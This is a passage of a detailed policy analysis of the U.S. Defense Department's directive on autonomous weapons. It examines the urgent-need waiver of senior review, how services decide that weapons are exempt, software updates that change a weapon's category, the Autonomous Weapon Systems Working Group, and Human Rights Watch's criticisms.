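Treaties cover part of what the directive leaves out. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines, which binds the United States, requires anchored contact mines to become harmless if they break loose. It also bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing, which matters for Hammerhead. But its restrictions on mines apply only to those that explode on contact, and it sets no standard for how well a mine must distinguish one submarine from another. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts how the United States may use mines on land, but it doesn't apply to anti-ship mines at sea.

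*DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, includes separate ones on the law of war, arms control compliance, electronic warfare and information operations, which can include cyber operations. New mines and cyber weapons need a legal review, as other weapons do. That review determines whether their use can be lawful, which is a less demanding test than showing that the software works reliably against an enemy trying to fool it.

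Federal law adds some congressional oversight of cyber weapons. The Pentagon must report the results of its legal reviews every quarter and must generally notify the defense committees within 48 hours after using a cyber capability as a weapon. The senior review, by contrast, must take place before troops may use the weapon.

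## The urgent-military-need waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-highest official, can waive the senior review for a weapon that fits none of the four exemptions. Unlike the exemptions, which depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, the waiver depends on how urgently the military needs it. Paragraph 4.2 of the directive sets out the whole procedure in one sentence. In cases of "urgent military need", certain officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive Section 4, which describes the review, and paragraph 1.2.c, which makes it mandatory.

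### Who asks and who decides

Four officials may request a waiver: the Under Secretaries for Policy, for Research and Engineering, and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same four conduct the review, with three taking part at each stage. A general who wants a weapon quickly, or the service building it, has to persuade one of them to make the request.

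The Deputy Secretary then decides alone and doesn't have to consult the other reviewers or check anything on their lists. A waiver can cover one or both reviews, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*. The Deputy Secretary could presumably limit a waiver to one campaign or to six months, but the directive doesn't require any limit.

The directive doesn't define "urgent military need." Programs must document a finding that a weapon is exempt, but the directive requires no written record of a waiver or the reasons for it. It also requires no notice to anyone outside the Pentagon, although Congress has since required notice to its defense committees. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* contains the text of that requirement.

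The directive's flow chart leaves out the waiver and ends a failed review with the instruction not to develop or field the weapon. But paragraph 4.2 doesn't require officials to request a waiver before the review. An official who voted for a weapon that the review rejected could apparently then ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver.

### What changed in 2023

| | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
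| Who may ask | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, **and** Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy, for Acquisition and Sustainment, for Research and Engineering, **or** Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Who decides | Deputy Secretary | Deputy Secretary |
| Reason | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
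| Legal review | The waiver cannot lift it | No exception |

The change from "and" to "or" matters because the three officials who could request a waiver in 2012 were the same three who had to approve the weapon. If they had to ask together, any one of them could block a waiver as easily as an approval. A waiver could then spare them from going through their checklist, but it couldn't override a reviewer who thought the weapon unsafe.

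The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering can now ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review even if the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman both object to the weapon. Scharre also takes the new wording to mean that the officials don't all need to agree. The old wording was not perfectly clear, since a rule that three people "may request" something can also mean that each of them may request it alone.

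The other two changes to who can request a waiver and why are smaller. The Vice Chairman replaced the Chairman, as in the review itself. Dropping "operational" could widen the grounds for a waiver. An operational need suggests that troops lack something for a current or expected operation, whereas a "military need" might include catching up with a rival's drones in peacetime. But the drafters may only have meant to shorten the phrase.

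### Can a weapon skip the legal review?

Section 4's lists for reviewers include a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can now waive all of Section 4, so paragraph 4.2, read alone, seems to let the Pentagon field an autonomous weapon that no lawyer has examined.

Other rules prevent this. Paragraph 2.9.c, which is outside Section 4, requires the services to have lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. It relies on separate directives, 5000.01 on acquisition and 2311.01 on the law of war, and a waiver under paragraph 4.2 doesn't affect either. The practice is also much older than the directive. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) dates the American policy of reviewing weapons under the law of war to 1974.

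A waiver, like an exemption, can remove the guaranteed role of the Pentagon's General Counsel. The Department of Defense told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that an authorized attorney must review each weapon, but that its policy prescribes no particular formal procedure. A lawyer in the military service that wants the weapon could therefore do the review without the General Counsel.

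That lawyer may be competent, but would be under more pressure to say yes. A careful service would probably still consult the General Counsel, who remains responsible for guidance on significant legal issues in autonomous weapons. The 2012 text required that consultation even after a waiver, so deleting the requirement weakens the legal check without removing it.

### An escape from the review, not the directive

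Scharre describes paragraph 4.2 as an "escape clause from the approval process entirely". Breaking Defense reported that both the 2012 and 2023 versions let the Deputy Secretary waive "most aspects" of the review. Scharre's description fits the 2023 text better, because the Deputy Secretary may waive the parts that contain the approvals and everything the reviewers must verify. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also describes the waiver as covering the senior-level review, without exceptions. "Most aspects" fits the 2012 waiver well, because that waiver left the legal review in place.

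The 2012 waiver may have been weaker still, because it applied to an enclosure, while paragraph 4.d in the main text separately required the three approvals. A strict reader could have concluded that the officials still had to approve the weapon, but without going through the list. The 2023 text avoids this problem by naming paragraph 1.2.c, which replaced 4.d.

The rest of the directive still applies to a weapon that avoids the review entirely. A weapon with a waiver is in roughly the same position as an exempt one, and its developers have nearly all the same duties.

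Paragraph 2.12.c bars combatant commanders from using weapons outside the exempt roles without specific approval under paragraph 1.2.c. A weapon with a waiver has no such approval, so a literal reading would forbid the use that made the waiver necessary. That can't be the intention, and the waiver presumably takes the place of the approval, but the directive could have made this clear in a few more words.

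### An attack drone in six weeks

Suppose the United States is at war and enemy rocket launchers are hitting its bases. The launchers fire and drive away within minutes, and jamming cuts the radio links of any drone sent after them. Within six weeks, a commander wants a drone that can search a 20-by-20-kilometer area, recognize launchers and destroy them without contacting anyone. A company already sells a drone that attacks targets its operator has selected, and it offers to add a mode in which the software selects the targets.

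With the new mode, the drone needs the senior review because it is no longer semi-autonomous, it uses explosives, and it hunts launchers instead of intercepting their rockets. The commander reports the need through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the Vice Chairman requests a waiver, and the Deputy Secretary grants it for both stages the same day. The drone is still subject to the requirements for exempt weapons. Before its first mission, the service that buys it must design it for appropriate human judgment, limit its attacks in time and area, protect it against hacking, test it realistically, obtain a legal review, train its operators and meet the AI principles. In testing, the service must look for unexpected behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone with new data. Once the drone is in use, the service must watch for changes in the drone's design or surroundings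 that call for more tests.

The waiver removes the three officials' votes and their explicit check on risks to non-targets. In this case, non-targets might include civilian trucks that look like launchers from above.

Testing could easily take longer than any step the waiver removes. The directive doesn't specify a number of trials, but simple statistics give a rough estimate. If a drone has a probability *p* of attacking the wrong vehicle on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 percent, testers need 299 flawless flights, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At 20 flights a day, that takes 15 days, which fits the commander's schedule. To show that *p* is below 0.1 percent, they need 2,995 flawless flights, or about 150 days. Simulations can shorten this, but only if they resemble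 the battlefield closely enough.

Wood and Hamilton describe the same difficulty for weapons that use machine learning. Testing one version can take longer than a supplier needs to produce the next, and a small change in the training data can significantly alter how the software behaves. Less bureaucracy doesn't solve this problem, and neither does a waiver, because the testing duties in Section 3 of the directive still apply. A service in a hurry will be tempted to interpret "rigorous" or "realistic" testing loosely, and a waiver removes the review in which the three officials could object.

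### How the Pentagon handles other urgent needs

The Pentagon has a much more detailed procedure for buying equipment urgently. *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, defines an urgent operational need as one that affects an ongoing or anticipated contingency operation, such as a war, and that could lead to deaths or the failure of a critical mission if unmet. If a combatant command, the Chairman or the Vice Chairman identifies the need as inherently joint, it is called a "joint urgent operational need" when the operation is under way, or a "joint emergent operational need" when the operation is only anticipated.

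The Department of Defense (2019) also restricted this procedure to equipment that the services can field in less than two years, and the Department of the Air Force (2025) uses the same limit in its version of the instruction. Under another Department of Defense policy, the services should not delay an interim solution, even one with less than the full capability, while they develop immature technology. In the example of the rocket launchers, the interim solution might be the company's existing drone, with an operator who selects each launcher before the link fails. It would miss some launchers that the new version might find, but it could go to the front without the senior review or a waiver.

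The Pentagon assesses urgently bought equipment after deployment, and troops' experience with it also informs a later decision about its future. Within a year of the program entering its operations and support phase, the service must appoint an official to conduct a "disposition analysis", which considers the equipment's performance, any mishap data, and whether the military needs it in the long term, according to DAU.

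Paragraph 4.2 includes no definition, time limit or later review. A weapon that receives a waiver can also go through the urgent buying procedure and get the later analysis, but the waiver doesn't require the service to use that procedure. The analysis is also meant to assess something different, whether the equipment is worth keeping. A drone that destroys many launchers could do well in it even if the three officials would have rejected the drone because of the risk to civilian trucks.

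The urgent buying procedure doesn't replace the waiver either. DAU notes that officials who use it may tailor or waive regulatory requirements as appropriate, but the directive's definition of fielding applies however the Pentagon acquires a weapon. An urgently bought autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions therefore still needs the senior review or a waiver under paragraph 4.2.

The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, which assigns joint urgent needs to the services, works under the Deputy Secretary's authority, according to DAU. The Deputy Secretary, who decides whether to waive the review, is therefore also responsible for getting equipment to troops quickly. This probably leads to fast decisions, but it may also make the Deputy Secretary less inclined to refuse a waiver.

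### Has anyone received a waiver?

No waiver is publicly known. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the combination of features that triggers the review, or that any that did had received a waiver. The spokesperson's wording fits both explanations, because a weapon with a waiver is not "required" to undergo the review.

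The first explanation is more likely. The exemptions already covered guided missiles and the established missile defenses. Breaking Defense noted in the same article that the most advanced autonomous programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental. They didn't need a waiver because they hadn't reached formal development, where the first review takes place.

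Since then the Pentagon has said less. Mary Wareham, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, reported in January 2023 that when her group asked about past reviews, officials said they couldn't comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The lack of known waivers is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none, especially for the years after 2019.

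### Speed, responsibility and waivers that never end

The argument for the waiver is strongest when troops are already dying for lack of a weapon. According to a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, official policy is that the Pentagon's highest priority is giving forces in a conflict what they need to overcome unforeseen threats and reduce casualties. The guide includes a saying that an 80 percent solution in seven or eight weeks is much more valuable than a 95 percent solution in two years.

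Whether this holds for an autonomous weapon depends on which 20 percent is missing. A drone that finds only 80 percent of the launchers would still be very useful, but if 20 percent of the vehicles it attacked were not launchers, it might do more harm than good.

It is also unclear how much time a waiver saves. The directive sets no deadline for the senior review, so three officials who treated a request as urgent could finish in days. They would mostly be examining tests, training plans and legal reviews that the service has to complete anyway, so a service that had finished this work could probably get quick approval in a war. The waiver helps most when the work is unfinished or a reviewer objects, which is also when the review is most valuable. A waiver is easier to justify for the review before formal development, because it lets engineers start work at once and nobody is using the weapon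 yet.

Supporters can also point out that a waiver makes one senior civilian clearly responsible. The Deputy Secretary outranks the three Under Secretaries, and the directive doesn't require anyone of that rank to sign for an exempt weapon. If a drone with a waiver destroyed a school bus, the Deputy Secretary would struggle to blame a committee. But the public can hold the Deputy Secretary responsible only if it learns of the waiver, and the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish waivers.

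In a June 2026 letter about the Pentagon's plans to revise the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by restricting American access to its bases. He added that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents. Weapons fielded under a waiver carry the same risk, which is a good reason not to shorten their testing against enemy interference.

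Wood and Hamilton would rather speed up the reviews than skip them. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review runs alongside development instead of starting when a weapon is nearly ready. This would help most with weapons that companies begin designing before a war, and less with those that a commander requests during one.

The waiver's lack of an expiry date is harder to defend than its speed. If the war with the rocket launchers ended after four months, the drones could stay in service for 20 years under the same waiver. Changes to the drone might eventually trigger the senior review, because paragraph 4.1.b requires one for a non-exempt autonomous weapon that is a modification of one the officials never approved. But a service that didn't modify the drone would never have to submit it for review, and the Deputy Secretary could try to write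 the original waiver broadly enough to cover later versions.

A time limit would fix this. For example, each waiver could expire after a year unless the three officials had approved the weapon by then. The commander would still get the drone in six weeks, and the reviewers would have a year of combat records to examine.

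## Software updates and the working group: who decides that a weapon is exempt

The organization that builds a weapon is the first to judge whether it needs the senior review. This is usually a military service, but it can be Special Operations Command or a defense agency. Paragraph 2.9.e of the directive requires these organizations to submit any autonomous weapon "for which approval is required", so they must decide which weapons those are. If the Army concludes that its new drone is semi-autonomous, it submits nothing, and the three officials may never hear of the drone.

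The practical case for this arrangement is that the builder knows the weapon best, most guided weapons are easy to classify, and three of the Pentagon's busiest officials can't study every missile just to decide whether to review it. But the builder also has the most to gain from a finding that the weapon is exempt, because the senior review takes time and may end in a refusal.

### A box to check

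Before 2023, nothing in the buying process forced a service to consider whether a weapon needed the senior review. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), exempt weapons went through the ordinary acquisition approvals. As Scharre puts it, there was "no box to check", and it wasn't clear where a service should go to ask.

This casts doubt on CSIS's 2022 argument that perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigor was that no Pentagon organization had even tried to pass it. The difficulty may well have deterred some programs, but others may not have tried because nobody had asked them whether they needed to.

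Paragraph 2.2.b of the 2023 text requires the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to ensure that the Pentagon's acquisition guidance tells programs to document any finding that a weapon falls within one of the four exemptions. Programs should do this before formal development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition route they use. The second check is useful because a weapon's design and intended use can change a good deal in between.

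The paragraph only orders an official to put the requirement into other rules, so it doesn't create the record by itself. It also doesn't specify who in the service signs the finding, what evidence it needs, or whether anyone outside the service sees it.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has carried out this order. In July 2025 it was still using its instruction for the largest programs, the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020). That instruction had not changed since November 2021, so it couldn't have reflected an order written in 2023. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) still reproduces the Pentagon's 2019 instruction on urgent purchases.

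Other rules have changed since 2023. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a November 2024 update to the rules for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding. It also lists an April 2026 update to the instruction that governs the acquisition routes as a whole. That instruction would be the natural place for the new requirement, but the log gives only titles and dates, so it doesn't show whether either update included the requirement.

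The Pentagon has another opportunity to add it when updating its acquisition directives. The Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* orders the same Under Secretary to make those updates and remove references to JCIDS, the old process for deciding what equipment the military needs. The Pentagon replaced that process in January 2026, but Directive 3000.09 still requires designers to follow the JCIDS manual.

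### The working group

A service that isn't sure whether its weapon is exempt can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 text created. The Under Secretary for Policy approves the group's charter and picks its chair. The other members represent:

- the Under Secretaries for Acquisition and Sustainment and for Research and Engineering
- the General Counsel
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI
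- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions
- four parts of the Joint Staff, including the Chairman's lawyers

Everyone in the working group must be a federal employee or a serving member of the military, so a company's engineers can't join. The military services have no seats of their own, which should make the group's advice more independent of the organizations that want the weapons.

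When a weapon does go to senior review, the group supports the officials who decide. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, Horowitz described this work as helping to "put the paper package together". The group can also warn a service about problems reviewers are likely to raise, so engineers can fix them while changes are still cheap.

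The working group can only advise on whether a weapon needs the senior review. It does so only when a service, Special Operations Command, or a defense agency or field activity asks, and the directive doesn't oblige them to follow the advice. This works well for a program manager who is unsure whether a weapon needs the review, but one who suspects that it does has a reason not to ask, particularly since most of the group's members work for the officials who would conduct the review.

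It would help, without adding much work, if the services had to send the working group a copy of each exemption finding. Its members could read the doubtful ones and skip routine ones, such as those for homing missiles similar to many already exempted. The service would still make the first judgment, but its officials would know that the group might check it.

### When an update changes the category

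A weapon's category can change long after the service has bought it. Suppose the Army has a small attack drone whose operator selects each target on a screen. The drone has no other mode of attack, so it is semi-autonomous and exempt. Over two years, the manufacturer offers four software updates:

1. The drone can follow a selected truck through smoke.
2. The software highlights likely military trucks on the operator's screen.
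3. If the drone loses sight of the selected truck, it attacks the nearest truck of the same model.
4. The operator draws a box on a map, and the drone attacks any military truck it finds there.

The smoke and highlighting updates don't affect the exemption, because the operator still selects each truck. The map update makes the drone autonomous, because the operator selects an area and a type of target instead of particular trucks.

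The update for lost targets is the easiest to misclassify. Engineers might describe it as better tracking, but the drone would attack a truck that nobody selected, so it needs the senior review, as it would with the map update. No other exemption applies, since the drone uses explosives and isn't defending anything.

Two provisions cover this change. Paragraph 1.2.c requires approval for autonomous weapons that are "modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon system", and paragraph 4.1.b requires it for modifications of weapons that never went through the review, unless the new use is exempt. The drone's safe record doesn't count as approval, and the drone needs the review even if it keeps its old mode, because the requirement also covers weapons with both kinds of mode.

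The timing of the reviews is less clear. For smaller programs, the deadline for the first review depends on the preliminary design review, and a software update that takes three weeks to write may not have one. The deadline for the second review is easier to apply, because the Army can't put the new mode on its operational drones without approval, but officials might not see the software until it is finished.

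Testing gives the Army a good chance of noticing the change. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the service must test later changes and identify any new "operating states". The directive also refers to a "state transition matrix", which shows how a weapon can move from one state to another. For the drone, the important part would look like this:

| Change of state | Original software | With the map update |
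| --- | --- | --- |
| From searching to waiting for the operator | Possible | Possible |
| From waiting to attacking | Possible after the operator selects a truck | Possible after the operator selects a truck |
| From searching straight to attacking | Impossible | Possible |

The last row distinguishes a semi-autonomous weapon from an autonomous one. Under the directive, a change to this matrix may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, changes caused by machine learning also require new tests, so retraining the drone's software can mean more testing even when the drone stays in the same category.

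But the directive doesn't connect these tests to the exemption. A tester who finds the new path from searching to attacking must assess whether it is safe, but doesn't have to report it to the three officials. The tester's findings reach the officials only if someone recognizes that the path also ends the exemption.

### Updates to a weapon that officials have approved

A weapon that has passed the senior review doesn't need another one for every update. It needs one if the update changes its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures so "substantially" that it falls outside what the officials approved. A change in any one of these can be enough. Scharre calls this rule a "particularly consequential addition" because it makes clear that modified weapons can need approval again and describes the kinds of changes that matter.

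The directive doesn't define "substantially". Suppose the officials approved a drone that hunts rocket launchers in a desert. One plausible reading of the five tests is:

| What changes | Probably covered by the old approval | Probably needs a new review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | Engineers fix a fault that slowed the camera software | Engineers replace the software that recognizes launchers |
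| Missions | The drone protects a second base from the same launchers | The drone hunts launchers far behind enemy lines |
| Environments | A neighboring desert | A city |
| Targets | The same launcher in new paint | Any military truck |
| Countermeasures | More of the jamming that engineers planned for | Decoys built to fool the recognition software |

The answers also depend on how the officials wrote the approval. If they approved attacks on "enemy ground vehicles", the approval might already cover the change from launchers to trucks. A service that expects many updates therefore has a reason to request a broad approval at the start, which the officials have a reason to refuse.

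Small updates can also add up. Suppose each update changes the software's decision on 3 percent of a set of test images, chosen at random each time. After 20 updates, the decision will have changed at least once on about 46 percent of the images (1 − 0.97²⁰), although no single update looked substantial. On paper, the directive addresses this well by making the version that officials approved, not the previous update, the baseline for comparison, but somebody at the service must keep making that comparison.

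Paragraph 2.2.b requires a record of the finding that a weapon falls within an exemption, but not of the finding that an update is too small to need a new review. A service could repeatedly decide that changes weren't substantial without writing down why, unless another rule or the original approval required it to.

Under the countermeasures test, if the enemy starts using decoys and engineers modify the drone to recognize them, the modified drone may need a new review. If nobody modifies the drone, it is harder to argue that the rule applies, even though the unmodified drone is more likely to attack the wrong thing. The service would still have to monitor the change in conditions and arrange more tests if necessary.

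The five tests do not apply to an exempt autonomous weapon. The Navy could replace all the software that a supervised gun uses to recognize missiles, and the gun would remain exempt as long as it still defended a crewed ship in the permitted way. The Navy would have to test the new software, but the three officials would have no vote on it.

### What commanders may not do

A service's finding is based on how it intends to use a weapon, but the people who use it in war work for the combatant commanders. Paragraph 2.12.c therefore makes these commanders responsible for keeping the use and modification of weapons within the exemptions.

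The ban on modifying weapons matters more as software controls more of what weapons do. A unit may not be able to build a new seeker in the field, but it could perhaps install an update or turn on a mode that the manufacturer had disabled. Suppose jamming keeps cutting the links to the Army's drones, and a technician enables the map mode. The drones look the same, but the commander has now broken the rule, possibly without knowing it.

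Several people might notice that a weapon no longer fits its exemption. The technician's superiors could inspect the software, and the service must monitor changes to the weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and the CDAO must monitor and evaluate the AI in weapons. But these officials are mainly looking for weapons that perform badly. They might not notice a drone that destroyed the right trucks while operating in a mode its exemption didn't cover, and the directive doesn't order anyone to audit whether weapons stay within their exemptions.

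Records would make a breach easier to prove. The directive requires technologies that relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't explicitly require a weapon to log who or what selected each target. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require records of target selection, the software's decision logic and the operator's actions, detailed enough to review after an attack. With these records, an investigator could see that the drone had gone straight from searching to attacking.

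People outside the military have little chance of detecting a breach. Footage of a drone hitting a truck rarely shows whether a person or the software selected the truck. The Pentagon doesn't discuss individual reviews, so an outsider who learned how the drone had worked still wouldn't know whether the officials had approved that use.

### The Pentagon's capacity to check

There is almost no public information about what the working group has done since 2023. It isn't clear how often the group meets, how many services have asked for its advice, or whether the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office still exists in its original form. The lack of information is only weak evidence of decline, because the Pentagon said little about the review even when the group was new. If the office has closed or changed its name, requests should still go to the Under Secretary for Policy, whom the directive makes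 responsible for receiving them.

More is known about a related program, "Responsible AI", through which the Pentagon puts its five AI principles into practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the program in October 2026. The Responsible AI Division in the CDAO's office, which supports the program, had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

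The auditors also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, which coordinates the program across the Pentagon, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that during the gap, officials from four parts of the Pentagon had problems that the council could have helped with. It also reports that the division is unlikely to fill its vacancies during a restructuring. The auditors recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

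These findings are not about the senior review. The council is separate from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, and the division doesn't decide which weapons are exempt. We can't infer from three filled positions out of 10 how many people handle requests in the policy office. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the auditors also surveyed only 10 of the 378 AI projects that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, one from each of 10 organizations. They didn't choose the 10 in a way that would represent the rest.

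Still, the findings matter for weapons. Some of the surveyed projects involved target recognition, and three of the 10 respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The directive also relies directly on the Responsible AI program. The CDAO must help turn the AI principles and the 2022 plan into requirements that engineers can test. If that work is unfinished, the three officials and the services judging their own exempt weapons have a vaguer standard to apply.

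The council's history also shows how easily a coordinating body can stop working when its staff are busy. The weapons group is somewhat better protected because the directive defines its tasks and members and provides for a charter. But it too depends on people with other jobs, and two of its members have been under pressure. In August 2025, the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so two seats in the group are now in the same chain of command. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That office directs much of the testing that should catch a drone's new mode, though Congress may not accept the cut.

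### New organizations that the directive doesn't name

The Pentagon is also changing who buys and runs autonomous weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026).

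The command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and to start operating by 1 October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and creating the command requires legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gave the planners until the end of December to discuss with Congress both those authorities and the command's power to buy equipment. If Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

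Neither the portfolio manager nor Autonomous Warfare Command is on the list of organizations that may ask the working group whether a weapon needs review. The portfolio manager could probably ask through a military service if that service owns the program. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command on the list, presumably because it develops its own weapons. If Autonomous Warfare Command receives similar powers to develop weapons, it will have the same need for advice but no explicit right to request it.

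The same gap affects duties more important than advice. The directive makes the services, Special Operations Command, and the defense agencies and field activities responsible for designing, testing and legally reviewing autonomous weapons, and for submitting them for approval. The new command would still be subject to the senior review, because the directive applies to every part of the Pentagon and paragraph 1.2.c covers autonomous weapons regardless of who builds them. But no official at the command would have the specific duty to submit a weapon. Adding the command to both lists would solve this.

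It would not solve a conflict of interest that the new command could create. At present, a service usually decides that a weapon is exempt, and a combatant commander, who belongs to a separate organization, must keep its use within the exemption. A commander who both develops and uses drones could have both responsibilities. If that commander wrongly classified a drone as semi-autonomous, the same commander would be responsible for noticing the mistake.

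## Human Rights Watch's charge of loopholes and the replies

In February 2023, soon after the Pentagon reissued the directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a critical review of it. They accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy on autonomous weapons, but wrote that the new text kept some of the old one's "significant loopholes."

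The only loophole Human Rights Watch names is the waiver, though its charge sounds like an attack on the four exemptions. It discusses the exemptions in one short passage, where it grants that the exception for intercepting very fast or very large attacks "may be legitimate". It objects there that the Pentagon can still build autonomous weapons that target people, as long as senior officials approve them or the Deputy Secretary waives the review.

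Human Rights Watch may have conceded more than it meant to by describing the weapons under this exception as semi-autonomous. The exception covers weapons like Phalanx, which select their own targets while an operator supervises.

Other critics use the word "loophole" for the senior review itself. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) applied it to the rule that three officials may approve weapons outside the exempt uses. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* similarly calls permission for a lethal autonomous weapon a "waiver". Both terms wrongly imply that the directive forbids autonomous weapons unless somebody makes an exception. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the review is a stop sign rather than a red light, meaning that officials stop, check the situation, and may then go ahead.

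### What Human Rights Watch wants instead

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty and national laws to ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without "meaningful human control", as well as autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if people kept meaningful control over their use. Human Rights Watch also wants rules that bind agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, which the directive doesn't cover.

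Human Rights Watch would still object if the Pentagon removed the exemptions and the waiver, because three officials could approve a weapon that seeks out and attacks people. If there is no ban, it asks the Pentagon to limit waivers and to be open about its reviews.

The request for openness is its best point. The Pentagon official who refused to discuss specific weapons with campaigners in January 2023 also told them that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which ones it should review. Congress has since obtained more information, including a yearly report to the defense committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department must also notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration, according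 to AGORA.

These rules don't require the Pentagon to tell the public anything. It has good reasons to hide how a weapon recognizes targets, but it could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year without revealing much.

Another of Human Rights Watch's objections is much weaker. It argues that the 2023 text narrowed the definition of an "unintended engagement" to force against the wrong target, so the Pentagon no longer has to try to avoid other harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure. But the Pentagon's definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase Human Rights Watch leaves out of its quotation.

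### Stronger arguments against the exemptions

In a 2023 interview with Breaking Defense, Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, criticized the new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. He gave the example of a robot dog carrying supplies. Because an enemy might attack the dog, the Army could give it an autonomous cannon for self-defense without senior approval. If the dog then wandered near a formation of enemy tanks, it could fight them, as long as it didn't target humans. Kallenborn argued that in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as "defending" the vehicle that carries it.

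"Almost any" is an exaggeration, since an operator must be able to stop the cannon, and a dog that the Army sends out to destroy tanks isn't just defending itself. But he is right that the clause gives the Army a lot of discretion, since it lacks the older exemption's limits on area and kind of attack.

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that older defenses such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. Machine-learning software learns its rules from examples, and can make mistakes with high confidence in places unlike those in its training data. The group doesn't discuss the exemptions, but its point applies to them. One argument for exempting defensive weapons is that navies and armies have used them for decades. A new gun that recognizes its targets with a neural network would get the same exemption, even though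 experience with older weapons is little help in predicting how its software will behave.

The gun would still have to pass realistic tests and meet the Pentagon's AI principles. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which expects human supervision to turn into rubber-stamping, also accepts that defense against fast attacks is a special case. It wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. But its proposal lets operational commanders waive the minimum and excludes time-critical defensive systems, so weapons like Phalanx would be exempt.

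Critics in 2026 have worried less about the directive's wording than about the people who apply it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) responded to a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its products be used for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected that limit in February, which Human Rights Watch took as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Human Rights Watch added that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

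The memo doesn't seem to have changed the directive, since the Congressional Research Service still described that requirement as current policy in late March. The broader worry is harder to dismiss, because the exemptions depend on the services describing their own weapons honestly and on leaders wanting them to be honest.

### Why no weapon had needed the review by 2019

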